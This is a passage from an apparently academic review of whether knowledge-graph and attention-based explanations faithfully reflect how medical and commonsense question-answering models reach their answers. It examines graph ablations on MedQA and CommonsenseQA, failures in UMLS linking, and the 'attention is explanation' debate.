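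On OpenBookQA, the graph seems to add six points, and nearly all of that gain remains even with nearly all of the graph deleted. Raman and colleagues also replaced the output of the model's graph component with zeros. The model still scored 66.40%, keeping more than four of the six points with no information from the graph reaching the score. Training alongside a graph may have improved the text encoder more than training alone, or the text-only model may have scored low by chance. Either way, most of the improvement that researchers would credit to the graph had little to do with the facts available at test time, so a path displayed next to those answers could not have explained it.

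On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, each of the four simple alterations wiped out the gain, so the trained model did rely on something in the graph. Only the learned program preserved part of the gain, about 2.1 of 3.8 points. Its reward depended on how close the model's answers came to the correct ones, so it could search for the few relation labels that the model responds to and keep a useful signal there. This shows that a graph can help a model while making little sense to people, but not that nonsensical graphs are generally harmless. The results of the four simple alterations suggest that they aren't harmless on this benchmark.

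Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the highest-scoring paths for questions that MHGRN had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original graph averaged about 0.36 for making sense and about 0.1 for being relevant to the question and answer. The raters agreed only slightly, so the exact values mean little, but these paths were hardly even plausible. A reader would soon stop trusting them, whereas the warfarin path is much more convincing, which makes it harder to notice if a model has ignored it.

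### Needed for the task, or used by the model

Both experiments tested MHGRN on CommonsenseQA, and their results seem to conflict. Training it with irrelevant subgraphs barely lowered its accuracy, but corrupting the graph after training erased everything it had gained from the graph. The experiments used different text encoders, which may explain some of this. The same model could still show both results, because it can come to depend on the graph it was trained with even if it could have learned to do almost as well with an irrelevant one.

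Retraining a model without the right graph tests whether it *needs* the graph, since it may learn to reach the answers another way. Altering the graph at test time tests whether a trained model *uses* it, since frozen weights can't adapt. A model can use a graph it didn't need, just as a pharmacist who trained with an interaction checker may do as well in an exam as one who trained without it, but much worse if somebody takes the checker away on the day.

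An explanation is a claim about one finished model, so altering the graph at test time, without retraining the model, comes closer to what a clinician wants to know. If accuracy holds up, the model's success didn't depend, on average, on whatever the researchers changed. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the corrupted graph is unlike anything the model saw in training, and some of the errors may come from that unfamiliarity rather than from the loss of a particular fact.

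Neither design tests a particular path when applied to the whole graph. Replacing every triple can support general suspicion of the graph or confidence in it, but testing the explanation in a single case, such as the bleeding man's, requires an intervention on the path in that case.

### Counting connections

A third kind of experiment keeps the graph but replaces the network that processes it. Wang and colleagues, whose Graph Soft Counter ignores the identity of concepts, also built an even simpler version that counts the connections of each type in a subgraph. A connection's type consists of its relation and the kind of concept at each end, for instance whether the concept came from the question or from the answer option. A small network turns the counts into a score, which the model adds to the text score.

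This counter reached 74.13% on the CommonsenseQA test questions, against 73.41% for QA-GNN and 68.69% for the text encoder alone. Graph Soft Counter reached 74.48%. It did best with a subgraph of only the concepts that appear in the question and the option, usually fewer than 32, without the concepts that the software adds to link them. In the warfarin case, such a subgraph would leave out CYP2C9, and therefore the whole mechanism by which the antibiotic raises the level of warfarin. A model of this kind can gain several points over a text encoder without the kind of facts that a chain of reasoning needs.

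A gain in accuracy does not show that a model reasons over facts in multiple steps, because the counter can't do such reasoning and achieves the same gain. QA-GNN may still do something other than count, since two models can be equally accurate by different means, as the shuffled graphs showed.

The result fits the loss that Raman and colleagues found when they swapped relation labels on CommonsenseQA, since scrambled labels would also ruin the counts. That benchmark may be a special case, though. As Raman and colleagues point out, its questions come from ConceptNet's own concepts and relations, so the labels could contain hints about the answers. Medical examiners don't write their questions from UMLS. But the counter's advantage isn't confined to CommonsenseQA, since Graph Soft Counter also beat QA-GNN on OpenBookQA, by 70.33% to 67.80%.

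### How much of the medical graph reaches the model

In medicine, the main evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who reviewed published systems and ran new experiments. The review covered 25 studies from 2020 to 2025 that gave UMLS a substantial role. Fifteen were on questions with fixed answer options, and the other ten were on free-text answers or related tasks.

The papers often leave unclear which facts their systems contained. Twenty-one of the 25 don't name the UMLS release they used, and the other four each name a different one. Nearly all use only two of the 23 tables in UMLS, concept names and relations, and one paper keeps only four relation types. Among the papers that describe their filtering, no two filter the same way. Eleven studies have public code, but only six of those let an outsider reconstruct how the system linked, retrieved and supplied the facts. So when two papers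 report different accuracies "with UMLS", their models may have been given quite different knowledge.

QA-GNN and GreaseLM use only DrugBank and the Disease Database. When Zeng and colleagues rebuilt that subset from a 2023 release, their software found an average of 0.99 concepts per MedQA question, compared with 67.5 with all of UMLS. They also inspected the developers' released files, which contain more links than the rebuilt subset. In those files, QA-GNN finds no concepts in 3.3% of the question texts and 58.8% of the answer options, and GreaseLM's rates are almost the same.

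A path can't end at an answer option that has no concept. For most options, then, these systems can't build the chain from question to answer that is supposed to justify the choice. The examination is only partly the cause. DRAGON, a related model with a broader vocabulary, finds no concept for 24.5% of the options, and MetaMap, an older linking program, finds none for about 1%.

#### Serine and ethanol

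The model still needs an input when linking fails. The GreaseLM paper mentions a blank dummy node for questions that yield no concepts. Zeng and colleagues found that the released code for QA-GNN, GreaseLM and similar systems inserts fixed substitutes, using serine, an amino acid, when the question has no concept and ethanol when the answer option has none. They could find no principle behind the choice.

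Suppose one of the options in the warfarin question were "missed doses" and the linking program found no match for it. The software would then look for connections between the patient's symptoms and alcohol, and it might find some that look sensible, because alcohol can cause bleeding in the gut. The graph part would score "missed doses" using facts about alcohol, which neither the question nor the option mentions. A clinician who saw ethanol in the displayed path would know that something had gone wrong, although she might well look for a drinking history first.

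The choice of substitute hardly affects the score. In three runs each, QA-GNN averaged 37.4% on MedQA with the serine and ethanol fallback, 38.0% with a random concept and 37.9% without retrieval. Runs within each condition varied by about as much as these averages differ.

#### Wrong concepts and lost concepts

A successful link may also point to the wrong concept. Zeng and colleagues manually checked all 219 links that two programs produced for the 40 answer options of ten MedQA questions. They marked a link correct if the option expressed the linked concept, generic if the concept was there but clinically uninformative, and wrong otherwise.

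| Linking program | Links | Correct | Generic | Wrong | Options with a correct link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMap | 180 | 35.6% | 25.0% | 39.4% | 40 of 40 |
| scispaCy | 122 | 46.7% | 18.9% | 34.4% | 36 of 40 |

More than a third of each program's links were wrong, though the check covered only ten questions and used the full UMLS vocabulary, not the subset in QA-GNN. MetaMap misses very few concepts because it links almost everything. On the MedQA test questions, which average 116.6 words, it finds an average of 116.5 concepts. Developers who switch to MetaMap to recover the missing answer options will also add many wrong concepts as starting points. Each can lead to a path whose triples are all true but which concerns something that isn't in the question.

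The software then prunes any subgraph with more than 200 concepts. In the released files, a question and option together produce about 298 concepts on average, and more than 70% of the subgraphs exceed the limit. About 1.5 concepts from the answer option remain after pruning. The graph network therefore receives mostly information about the patient described in the question and very little about the option it has to score. Since the four options share the same patient, the subgraph contains few facts that could distinguish them.

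### Retraining on seven medical graphs

All this suggests that the graph might not contribute much. Zeng and colleagues tested that by retraining QA-GNN and GreaseLM on MedQA with seven different graphs. Four came from UMLS releases between 2020 and 2023. A fifth used only the vocabularies that need no extra licence, and a sixth used only DrugBank and the Disease Database. The seventh was empty apart from serine and ethanol. They trained each model three times on each graph, using the model's published settings.

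QA-GNN's test accuracy was 37.5% to 38.7% with the six real graphs and 37.4% with the empty one, a difference within the variation between runs. On the questions set aside for development, it scored 38.9% with the empty graph and 38.8% with the 2020 release. Its average accuracy therefore barely changed when it received different facts for almost every question, or no relevant facts at all. With the same linking program, each later release changed the set of linked concepts for at least 99.4% of the MedQA questions.

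GreaseLM did not behave this way.

| Graph for GreaseLM | Test accuracy | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| UMLS 2020AA | 39.3% | 2.2 |
| UMLS 2021AA | 38.4% | 0.6 |
| UMLS 2022AB | 37.7% | 1.4 |
| UMLS 2023AA | 38.5% | 0.8 |
| Vocabularies without extra licence | 38.1% | 1.0 |
| DrugBank and Disease Database | 38.8% | 0.5 |
| Empty | 36.7% | 0.2 |

The empty graph came last, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. For five of the six real graphs, the gap is larger than the sum of the two standard deviations. Three runs per graph are few, but this looks like a real effect. Zeng and colleagues conclude that whether a graph helps at all depends on the system. GreaseLM is the model that seems to benefit from having a graph. One might not have guessed this from its architecture, which mixes text and graph so thoroughly that nobody can isolate the graph's share of an answer.

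It is unclear what GreaseLM gets from the graph. Its accuracy with different real graphs varied without a clear pattern, and the small subset from two sources did as well as all of UMLS. Perhaps the few facts in that subset are the ones that matter, or perhaps the model benefits from exchanging information with a well-filled graph, whatever its facts. None of the seven graphs was full of wrong facts, so the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Shuffling the subgraphs, as Aglionby and Teufel did, would have kept the graph full but made its contents irrelevant. If GreaseLM then scored 38% or more, the facts would not be the reason for the gain.

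Using a different UMLS download can change the accuracy of QA-GNN or GreaseLM by more than their published gains, which are 0.8 points for QA-GNN over its text encoder alone and 0.5 for GreaseLM over QA-GNN. Zeng and colleagues argue that past studies did not test UMLS under conditions that would reveal its contribution, because so little of it reached the decision. They do not conclude that medical graphs are useless. Their argument seems fair for UMLS as a whole, but whatever the cause, the weak link between graph and answer is a problem for the explanations these systems display.

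### Changed answers behind an unchanged average

QA-GNN averaged 38.1% on MedQA's 1,273 test questions with the 2020 graph and 37.4% with the empty one, or about 485 and 476 correct answers. The averages would be the same whether the graph corrected nine answers and changed no others, or corrected 109 and made 100 correct answers wrong.

One way to find out is to compare the two models question by question and test whether removing the graph changes more answers than retraining from a new random starting point does. Retraining alone changes many answers. Wang and colleagues compared runs of Graph Soft Counter that differed only in their random starting point. All the runs answered the same 69% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, while the model's average accuracy was about 74.5%. So on about one question in twenty, a typical run was right and at least one other run was wrong. Zeng and colleagues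 report only averages for their seven graphs, so the question remains open for medical examinations.

If a graph makes as many right answers wrong as it corrects, it does influence the model, so a displayed path might accurately report what tipped the decision. The path might still be of little use, because the graph would tip decisions towards wrong answers about as often as towards right ones.

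Another reason to alter the graph at test time when checking explanations is that this avoids the noise from retraining. The weights stay the same, so if the model answers deterministically, any changed answer must come from the altered graph. Zeng and colleagues instead retrained QA-GNN and GreaseLM for each graph, so their results are evidence about whether those models need the graph.

### Current language models as readers

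QA-GNN and GreaseLM answer fewer than two in five MedQA questions correctly, and current language models do far better. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested ten newer models from five families, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS. They gave these models UMLS facts as text in the prompt and used questions from MedQA, PubMedQA and MedMCQA, a large collection from Indian medical entrance exams.

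The study compared three ways of presenting the facts. The first lists the relations around the linked concepts. The second gives only paths that lead from the question to an answer option. The third adds definitions to those paths and states each concept's type, such as disease or drug. The paths with definitions worked best for most models on MedQA and MedMCQA, while the plain lists worked best for nine of the ten models on PubMedQA. Longer paths helped more than short ones in tests with the Qwen models. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the ranking of the three formats changed again.

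These results are useful for deciding how to write facts into a prompt. They are much less useful for judging whether the facts improve a model overall, because Zeng and colleagues counted only the questions that a model had first answered wrongly without the graph. They did this to concentrate on cases where the model's own knowledge falls short, but accuracy on such questions starts at zero and can only rise. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right without a graph. If added facts correct 25 of the 100 errors but also mislead the model on 30 questions it had right, the recovery rate is 25%, while overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't show which format improves overall accuracy most.

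Some recovery would also happen without any facts, because the models' output was partly random and asking the same question again would have turned some wrong answers into right ones. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, and many of the recovery rates in the small pilot with step-by-step reasoning lie between 15% and 30%. The more striking rates are based on few questions. GPT-OSS-20B recovered 9.1%, 54.5% and 36.4% with the three formats, which correspond to one, six and four questions out of eleven. A second run with no facts, and a third with facts about a different question, would show how much of the recovery is due to the content of the triples.

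### A graph module that raises accuracy

The most favourable recent result comes from Ma, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Relation-aware dynamic knowledge subgraph enhanced large language models*, who attached a graph network to two language models, Llama3 8B and Qwen 7B. Their system builds a UMLS subgraph of up to 128 concepts for each answer option and turns it into a vector $\tilde{z}$. It then combines this with the language model's vector $t$ for the question and option:

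$$h = g \odot t + (1 - g) \odot \tilde{z}$$

The gate $g$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes separately for each option. The text dominates where $g$ is close to 1, and the graph dominates where it is close to 0. This model also fuses the text and the graph, so a path from the graph part would be an incomplete explanation.

Ma and colleagues measured what the graph module adds by training the same language model first with LoRA and then with the module. LoRA is a low-compute form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

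| Benchmark and language model | LoRA | LoRA with graph module | Full fine-tuning, no graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Llama3 8B | 58.65% | 60.59% | 61.59% |
| MedQA, Qwen 7B | 57.32% | 60.49% | 61.64% |
| MedMCQA, Llama3 8B | 57.10% | 58.91% | 59.81% |
| MedMCQA, Qwen 7B | 55.04% | 56.75% | 57.28% |

The graph module raises accuracy in all four settings by 1.7 to 3.2 points, which is more than QA-GNN ever gained on MedQA. But in each setting, fine-tuning all the model's weights without a graph raises accuracy further. The complete system, which adds a second module that adjusts some weights separately for each answer option, beats full fine-tuning by 1.2 to 1.3 points. Removing the graph module from the complete system lowers accuracy by 1.4 to 3.0 points.

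This ablation only compares the model with and without the module. It has no condition in which the module receives a shuffled, random or empty graph. Removing the module also removes a graph network, a gate and their weights, any of which might have helped the model learn. The OpenBookQA result of Raman and colleagues shows that this can happen, since most of that gain survived when the graph part's output was zero. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) describes a control that keeps the training procedure the same but replaces the matching facts with randomly chosen ones in the same form. The gain of Ma and colleagues is evidence that the module is useful, but it would need such a control to count as evidence about medical facts.

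Ma and colleagues limit what a path from their system could explain by keeping only five broad kinds of relation (parent, child, broader, narrower and "other") and dropping the detailed labels. "Inhibits" and "induces" would presumably both count as "other", so the graph network would compute the same result whether sulfamethoxazole slowed the breakdown of warfarin or sped it up. If a screen displayed the detailed label from UMLS, the graph network would never have received the most important word in the explanation.

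Ma and colleagues also looked for signs that the graph favours correct answers. For each concept in an answer option, they found the nearest concept from the question and scored the distance $d$ between them as $1/(1+d)$, or zero if it was more than two steps. An option's "support" is the average score of its concepts. On MedQA, correct options averaged 0.690 and wrong ones 0.452. However, a direct connection scores only 0.5, and only concepts that appear in the question itself, at distance zero, score higher. An average of 0.690 therefore requires that at least 38% of the concepts in correct options, averaged over the questions, also appear in the question. A good part of the support thus comes from shared concepts, which a program could detect without using any relations between concepts.

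When the system answered wrongly, the option it chose had more support on average than the correct one. With Llama3 8B, the averages were 0.635 and 0.566 on MedQA, and 0.701 and 0.502 on MedMCQA. Ma and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the medical evidence. We would expect the same pattern if the graph module had drawn the model towards well-connected options, but also from a language model with no graph, because a wrong option that shares concepts with the question can look plausible. If the wrong choices of their LoRA model without the graph module had equally high support, the graph module would not be needed to explain the pattern.

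## Attention weights as explanations

Replacing a whole graph can show whether a model depends on it, but a developer who displays a path is making the narrower claim that these few connections mattered for this answer. Developers of fused models usually base that claim on attention weights, which the model computes anyway and which are easy to draw.

### From weights to a path

QA-GNN computes the attention weight $\alpha_{st}$, which scales the message from node $s$ to node $t$, by comparing two vectors, a query $q_s$ for the sender and a key $k_t$ for the receiver:

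$$\gamma_{st} = \frac{q_s^\top k_t}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad \alpha_{st} = \frac{\exp(\gamma_{st})}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\gamma_{st'})}$$

Here $D$ is the length of the vectors. Each vector combines the node's current representation, its relevance score and its type (for instance, whether it came from the question or the answer option). The key also includes the relation between the two nodes. The sum runs over $s$ and all its neighbours, so the weights leaving a node add up to 1.

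An attention weight is therefore a share of a fixed total, and its size depends on how many connections divide that total. Suppose CYP2C9 has three neighbours in the subgraph and warfarin has 49. If each node's total is split evenly among its neighbours and itself, every connection from CYP2C9 gets 0.25 and every connection from warfarin gets 0.02. A map that shows weight as line thickness would draw CYP2C9's connections more than ten times as thick as warfarin's, only because CYP2C9 has fewer neighbours.

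Yasunaga and colleagues use a search to turn the attention weights into an explanation. The search starts at the context node, follows the largest weights to concepts from the question, and continues towards the answer. For one everyday question, it goes from "elevator" and "basement" to "building" and then to the model's answer, "office building". For another, it searches from both ends and connects "crab" to "salt water" through "sea" and "ocean". Both paths make sense, but every answer option has its own subgraph and weights, so the same search would often find a path to a rejected option as well. An explanation that covers only the chosen option therefore can't show why the model chose it.

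Some evidence suggests that the weights respond sensibly to the question. In the question about a round brush that is *not* used for hair, the context node's weights are spread out in the first round. By the last round, the weight on "round brush" is large and the weight on "hair" is small. Deleting the "not", which changes the answer, also makes the weight on "hair" large. But the weights may still have no effect on the answer, because a text encoder that has processed the negation could change both. Ruling that out would require changing only the weights while keeping the question fixed.

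In *FiTs*, Cao, Ye and colleagues (2023) use attention weights to compare the original GreaseLM with a version trained using their FiTs method. Their example is a commonsense question about playing tennis. The original model gives the most weight to "play" when it scores the option "exercise", and to "continue" when it scores "victory". The FiTs-trained model gives the most weight to "encourage" for both options. Cao and colleagues regard "encourage" as the key to the question and conclude that the FiTs-trained model behaves more like a person reasoning.

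They compared the model's weights with their own idea of which concept was important, so the example is evidence of plausibility. They also use only the weights from the last round of message passing. By then, the vector for "encourage" already contains information from its neighbours and from the question text, so a large weight on it need not mean the concept itself mattered.

### An attention map for medical questions

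*Harnessing the Power of Knowledge Graphs to Enhance LLM Explainability* (Shariatmadari, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for MedQA that combines a language model with a graph network and is built around its attention display. The software extracts UMLS terms from the question and its options, and the graph network gives each term a vector. BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, summarises the question and options as a vector. A single attention layer compares this summary with every term, and the screen shades each term according to its weight.

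In one example, the model correctly chooses *Staphylococcus aureus*, with a large weight on "lung consolidation". Shariatmadari and colleagues consider this weight clinically relevant because the bacterium can cause pneumonia, which fills part of the lung. In the other example, the model wrongly chooses "a history of stroke or venous thromboembolism", with a large weight on "cerebrovascular accident", the medical term for a stroke. They take this as a sign of misunderstanding or overemphasis. Both interpretations are reasonable, but Shariatmadari and colleagues already knew the correct answers. The same weight on "cerebrovascular accident" would have looked like good reasoning if the stroke option had been correct.

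Shariatmadari and colleagues call their explanations "plausible", which is fair, and leave faithfulness to future work. Their model answers 30.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 27.9% for BioBERT alone and 25% for guessing. This is another reason for caution, because a model this close to guessing can still produce sensible-looking maps.

### When a second model writes the explanation

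A ranked list of concepts is hard to read, so *LMExplainer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate language model to turn it into prose. It first combines a language model, such as RoBERTa or Llama 2, with a graph network that closely follows QA-GNN's. Once this combined model has chosen an answer, the software ranks the concepts by their attention in the last round. It then gives a GPT model the top concepts, the question, the options and the chosen answer, with instructions to explain why each concept supports that answer and then why the other options were less likely.

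This adds a second gap to the one between attention and influence. The GPT model receives only words, not the vectors or scores behind them, so it has to make up the connection between each concept and the answer. It also has no way to report that a concept was irrelevant or counted against the answer, because the instructions assume that every concept supports the answer.

One of their own examples shows the problem. The question is what parents tell a child to do on the weekend, and the model wrongly answers "clean room". The top five concepts are "place baseball", "asleep", "subway", "ups" and "mentors". The GPT model gives a reason for each one. It suggests that "subway" could symbolise daily routines and so point to regular tasks such as cleaning a room. A reader who saw only the list would suspect a fault in the question-answering model or the ranking, but the GPT model's prose makes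 the list look like an argument. A fluent writer could just as easily justify the concept "ethanol", which some medical systems insert when entity linking fails.

Chen and colleagues report a faithfulness score produced by another GPT model, which they ask to act as a perfectly accurate language model and rate each explanation from 1 to 5. In a test on 20 questions, a cut-off of 3 separated all the right answers from the wrong ones. They present this as a strength because it helps users decide when to trust the model. But a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should also score highly, since it accurately reports how the model went wrong. Because the score follows correctness so closely, it is probably measuring correctness rather than faithfulness.

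The explanations also received high human ratings for trustworthiness, 0.95 from experts and 0.86 from 50 members of the public on a scale from 0 to 1. These ratings measure plausibility, and if the explanations are as unconstrained as the subway example suggests, high trust is a reason for concern.

It is also unclear which model the prose describes. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 2 scores 78.2% alone and 77.4% when joined to the graph network. Chen and colleagues count the explanations as a benefit gained with little loss of accuracy. But the attention weights come from the combined model, so someone who wants to understand the original Llama 2 would be reading about a different model.

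### The dispute of 2019

Researchers had already argued at length about attention in text-only models before these displays appeared. The models they studied produce a vector for each word, then make a prediction from the sum of these vectors, weighted by attention. This should be an easy case for attention as an explanation, because the single attention layer is so close to the output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should not produce the same prediction. They tested both conditions on eight classification datasets and two question-answering tasks. For the first condition, they compared attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector, and with the effect of leaving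 a word out. Those two measures agreed well with each other but only weakly with attention.

For the second condition, they took trained models and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random. Then, for each text, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found very different ones. They argued that if a model gives the same prediction when the weight on "brilliant" in a film review moves to an unrelated word, the original weight on "brilliant" can't be the reason for the prediction.

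In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) also altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers, but tested whether removing a large weight changes the output more than removing a small one. It often did, though not reliably, and ranking the weights by gradients predicted the effects better than ranking them by size.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison with gradients convincing but criticized the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights with a component that learned alongside the rest, so it would not produce weights that somebody inserts by hand. Searching separately for each text also leaves a lot of freedom, since for an average film review the search can adjust 179 weights and has to preserve only one output number. QA-GNN has a similar imbalance,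 with up to 200 concepts and one score per answer option.

They proposed four tests of their own. Two of their datasets contain hospital discharge summaries, which average around 2,000 words and word fragments. In one, the model decides whether the patient has diabetes, and in the other, whether the patient's anaemia is acute or chronic.

One test replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. If the model performs just as well, attention can hardly explain its predictions. Another test gives the learned weights to a much simpler model, which processes each word without its context, to see whether they improve its performance. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1.

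| Model and source of weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| Original model, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Simple model, weights from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Simple model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

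Learned attention improved the original model on both medical tasks but made almost no difference on two news datasets. The weights also improved a model that did not produce them, so they must contain information about which words matter for the diagnosis.

The adversary in the last row comes from a stricter version of Jain and Wallace's search. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while using different attention. For each text, training minimised

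$$\text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ pushes the attention further from the original. The search succeeded, though it could not move the weights as far as Jain and Wallace had. On diabetes, one adversary had the same F1 score as the original, 0.775, with an average attention distance of 0.41 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. Two models can therefore be equally good at spotting diabetes in a discharge summary and highlight substantially different words.

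Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the adversary's weights are a poor guide for the simple model on diabetes, and conclude that the original weights contain information the alternatives lack. This argument is weaker than it looks, because they tested a more extreme adversary whose F1 score on diabetes had already fallen to 0.690. They did not report the same test for the adversary that matched the original model. On anaemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones, which they attribute partly to the data and partly to the weights having stayed closer to the original.

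In their remaining test, they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied considerably between runs. They argue that this makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less remarkable than they seemed. The variation is also a problem for anyone interpreting a single attention map, because another training run might have highlighted other words.

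Much of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace want to know how responsible each word is for the prediction, which requires one correct account or a few similar ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides one possible explanation, and that several can coexist if the aim is a plausible rationale. They accept that Jain and Wallace's second condition makes sense if the aim is a faithful account, and that their own adversaries should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as faithful. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest on why a system chose its answer, and neither supports reading a single attention map as the reason.

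### Following attention through several rounds

Unlike those text models, graph networks pass messages along their connections in several rounds. QA-GNN uses five, with new attention weights in each, and a connection's effect depends on what happens to its message afterwards. Many attention displays leave this out by averaging each connection's weights over the rounds or showing only one round.

Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, propose following each message to the node where the network makes its prediction. In words, the score of a connection from $i$ to $j$ is

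$$\sum_{\text{rounds}} (\text{its weight in that round}) \times (\text{total weight of the later routes from } j \text{ to the target})$$

A route's weight is the product of the weights along it. For example, suppose a network with two rounds makes its prediction at the "warfarin" node. The weights below are invented, and the node's own previous vector has a weight of 0.3 in the second round.

| Connection | Weight in each round | Average | Traced score |
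|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfamethoxazole to CYP2C9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| CYP2C9 to warfarin | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.13 |

Averaging the attention weights makes the connection from the antibiotic to the enzyme CYP2C9 look nine times as important as the other connection, but it scores lower once we account for how messages reach warfarin. The antibiotic's message can reach warfarin only through CYP2C9, where the next connection reduces it to a tenth. A message sent from the antibiotic in the second round arrives at CYP2C9 too late to reach warfarin.

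To find out which score is more faithful, Shin and colleagues suppressed the attention on one connection at a time and measured how much the network's confidence in its prediction fell. They did this for 100 nodes in each of seven real-world graphs. In most of these graphs, the nodes are scientific papers, the connections are citations, and the task is to predict each paper's subject. The table gives the correlation between a connection's score and the fall in confidence for two-round networks on three of the graphs. GAT is the standard attention network for graphs, and GATv2 is a later version that computes attention weights differently.

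| Graph | GAT, averaged | GAT, traced | GATv2, averaged | GATv2, traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Pubmed | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Arxiv | 0.08 | 0.78 | −0.06 | 0.05 |

In GAT, traced weights are a good guide to which connections affect the prediction, while averaged weights are a very poor one. With a third round, the correlation on Cora drops to 0.10 for averaged weights but stays at 0.86 for traced weights. So the poor results for averaging come largely from how people read the weights.

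Tracing works much less well in GATv2, where even traced weights barely correlate with the change in confidence. Traced weights are better at the easier task of predicting which connections, when suppressed, change the predicted subject. On Cora, a connection that does so ranks above one that doesn't about 96% of the time by traced weight, compared with 62% by averaged weight. Shin and colleagues leave the effect of different attention designs to future work. QA-GNN uses another formula for its weights, so tracing may not work as well there as it does in GAT.

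Their test is also fairly mild. It sets a connection's raw attention score to zero before the network converts scores into shares, so the connection stays in place and is weakened only if its raw score was positive. This avoids giving the network an unfamiliar graph, but a test that changes attention may favour explanations built from attention. It also can't show what would happen if the fact itself were different, for instance if "inhibits" became "induces".

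### What a weight leaves out

Tracing can't show how much each message contributed, or in which direction, because the weights alone don't contain that information. In QA-GNN's update rule, a weight multiplies a message, and the effect depends on both. Suppose three messages reach a node with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and at full strength they would change an option's score by 0.1, 2 and −3. Their actual contributions are then 0.07, 0.4 and −0.3. An attention map would rank the first connection highest although it contributes least. The map also wouldn't show that the last connection counted against the option, because attention weights are never negative.

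Connections can also depend on one another. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, prove that the output of a graph network with more than one layer is not a simple sum of separate effects from each connection, even for small changes. Their proof covers networks without attention, but the warfarin chain shows why the difficulty is general. If the connection from CYP2C9 to warfarin is missing, the one from the antibiotic to CYP2C9 has no effect along that route. A map that gives every connection its own thickness has to divide the joint effect between the two, and it is hard to say how much belongs to each.

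Medical writing sometimes skips these difficulties by describing attention as what a model focuses on. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Fuellen, Jarchow and Põder (2026) write that attention lets a model focus on critical elements such as symptoms or lab values while ignoring less relevant data. They add that they use words like "attention" and "focus" in a qualified sense, and that their topics, which they obtained by prompting GPT-o1, are hypotheses.

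Their example is a rehabilitation plan that ChatGPT-4 wrote for a stroke case. They take the plan's fit with the case as a sign that the model focused on the relevant details, but nobody measured its attention. They also use the case to illustrate generic, textbook-like answers, which a model could give while making little use of its details. A clinician who learns from such an account that attention means focus may read too much into attention maps.

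### Two ways an attention map can mislead

An attention map can be wrong about which connections mattered inside the graph part, or it can be right about them when the graph part hardly affected the answer. These cases can be told apart in the earlier example with added scores, where the interaction had a text score of 3.0 and a graph score of 0.8. Suppose the map gives a large weight to the connection between sulfamethoxazole and CYP2C9. If suppressing that connection leaves the graph score at about 0.8, the map was wrong about the graph part. If the graph score falls to 0.1, the map was right, but the interaction still scores higher than liver failure, 3.1 to 2.4, so the clinician would be looking at an accurate account of the graph part when the graph part did not decide the answer.

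Better ways of reading attention can only correct errors in reporting how a network used its graph. The networks that Shin and colleagues tested have no separate text encoder, so everything that affects the prediction passes through the graph. But QA-GNN did about as well with shuffled subgraphs, so even a perfectly accurate account of how it used the graph could be irrelevant to its prediction.

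Cao and colleagues tried to separate the contributions of text and graph by editing the CommonsenseQA test questions. In one version, every option had the text of the correct answer but kept its own subgraph. GreaseLM still picked the right subgraph 73.4% of the time, close to its usual accuracy of 73.6%. However, only one of the five subgraphs was retrieved for the answer that the text now names, so the model could find it by matching names, without using any facts. Even a very weak graph signal can also decide between options when their text is identical, so the result does not establish that the graph has a strong influence.

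In the other version, the options kept their own texts, but all had the correct answer's subgraph. Accuracy fell only to 69.0%, so the model could usually choose correctly when every option had the same graph. Even this figure is hard to interpret, because the shared subgraph matched only the correct option's text.

A cleaner test would be relatively easy to run on the medical model of Shariatmadari and colleagues, since it has a single attention layer between the text and the graph. For the *Staphylococcus* question, they could suppress "lung consolidation" and see whether the answer changes, then do the same with a term that had a small weight. If the shading is faithful, suppressing heavily weighted terms should change more answers over many questions than suppressing lightly weighted ones. Replacing all the terms with those from another patient's question would show how much the answers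 depend on the graph.

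## Written explanations from models given graph facts

A prompted model gets graph facts as text and writes both an answer and the reasons for it, usually as prose or a list of triples. In LMExplainer, one model had to invent reasons for another model's answer. A prompted model explains its own answer, but its reasons still may not accurately describe the computation that produced the answer.

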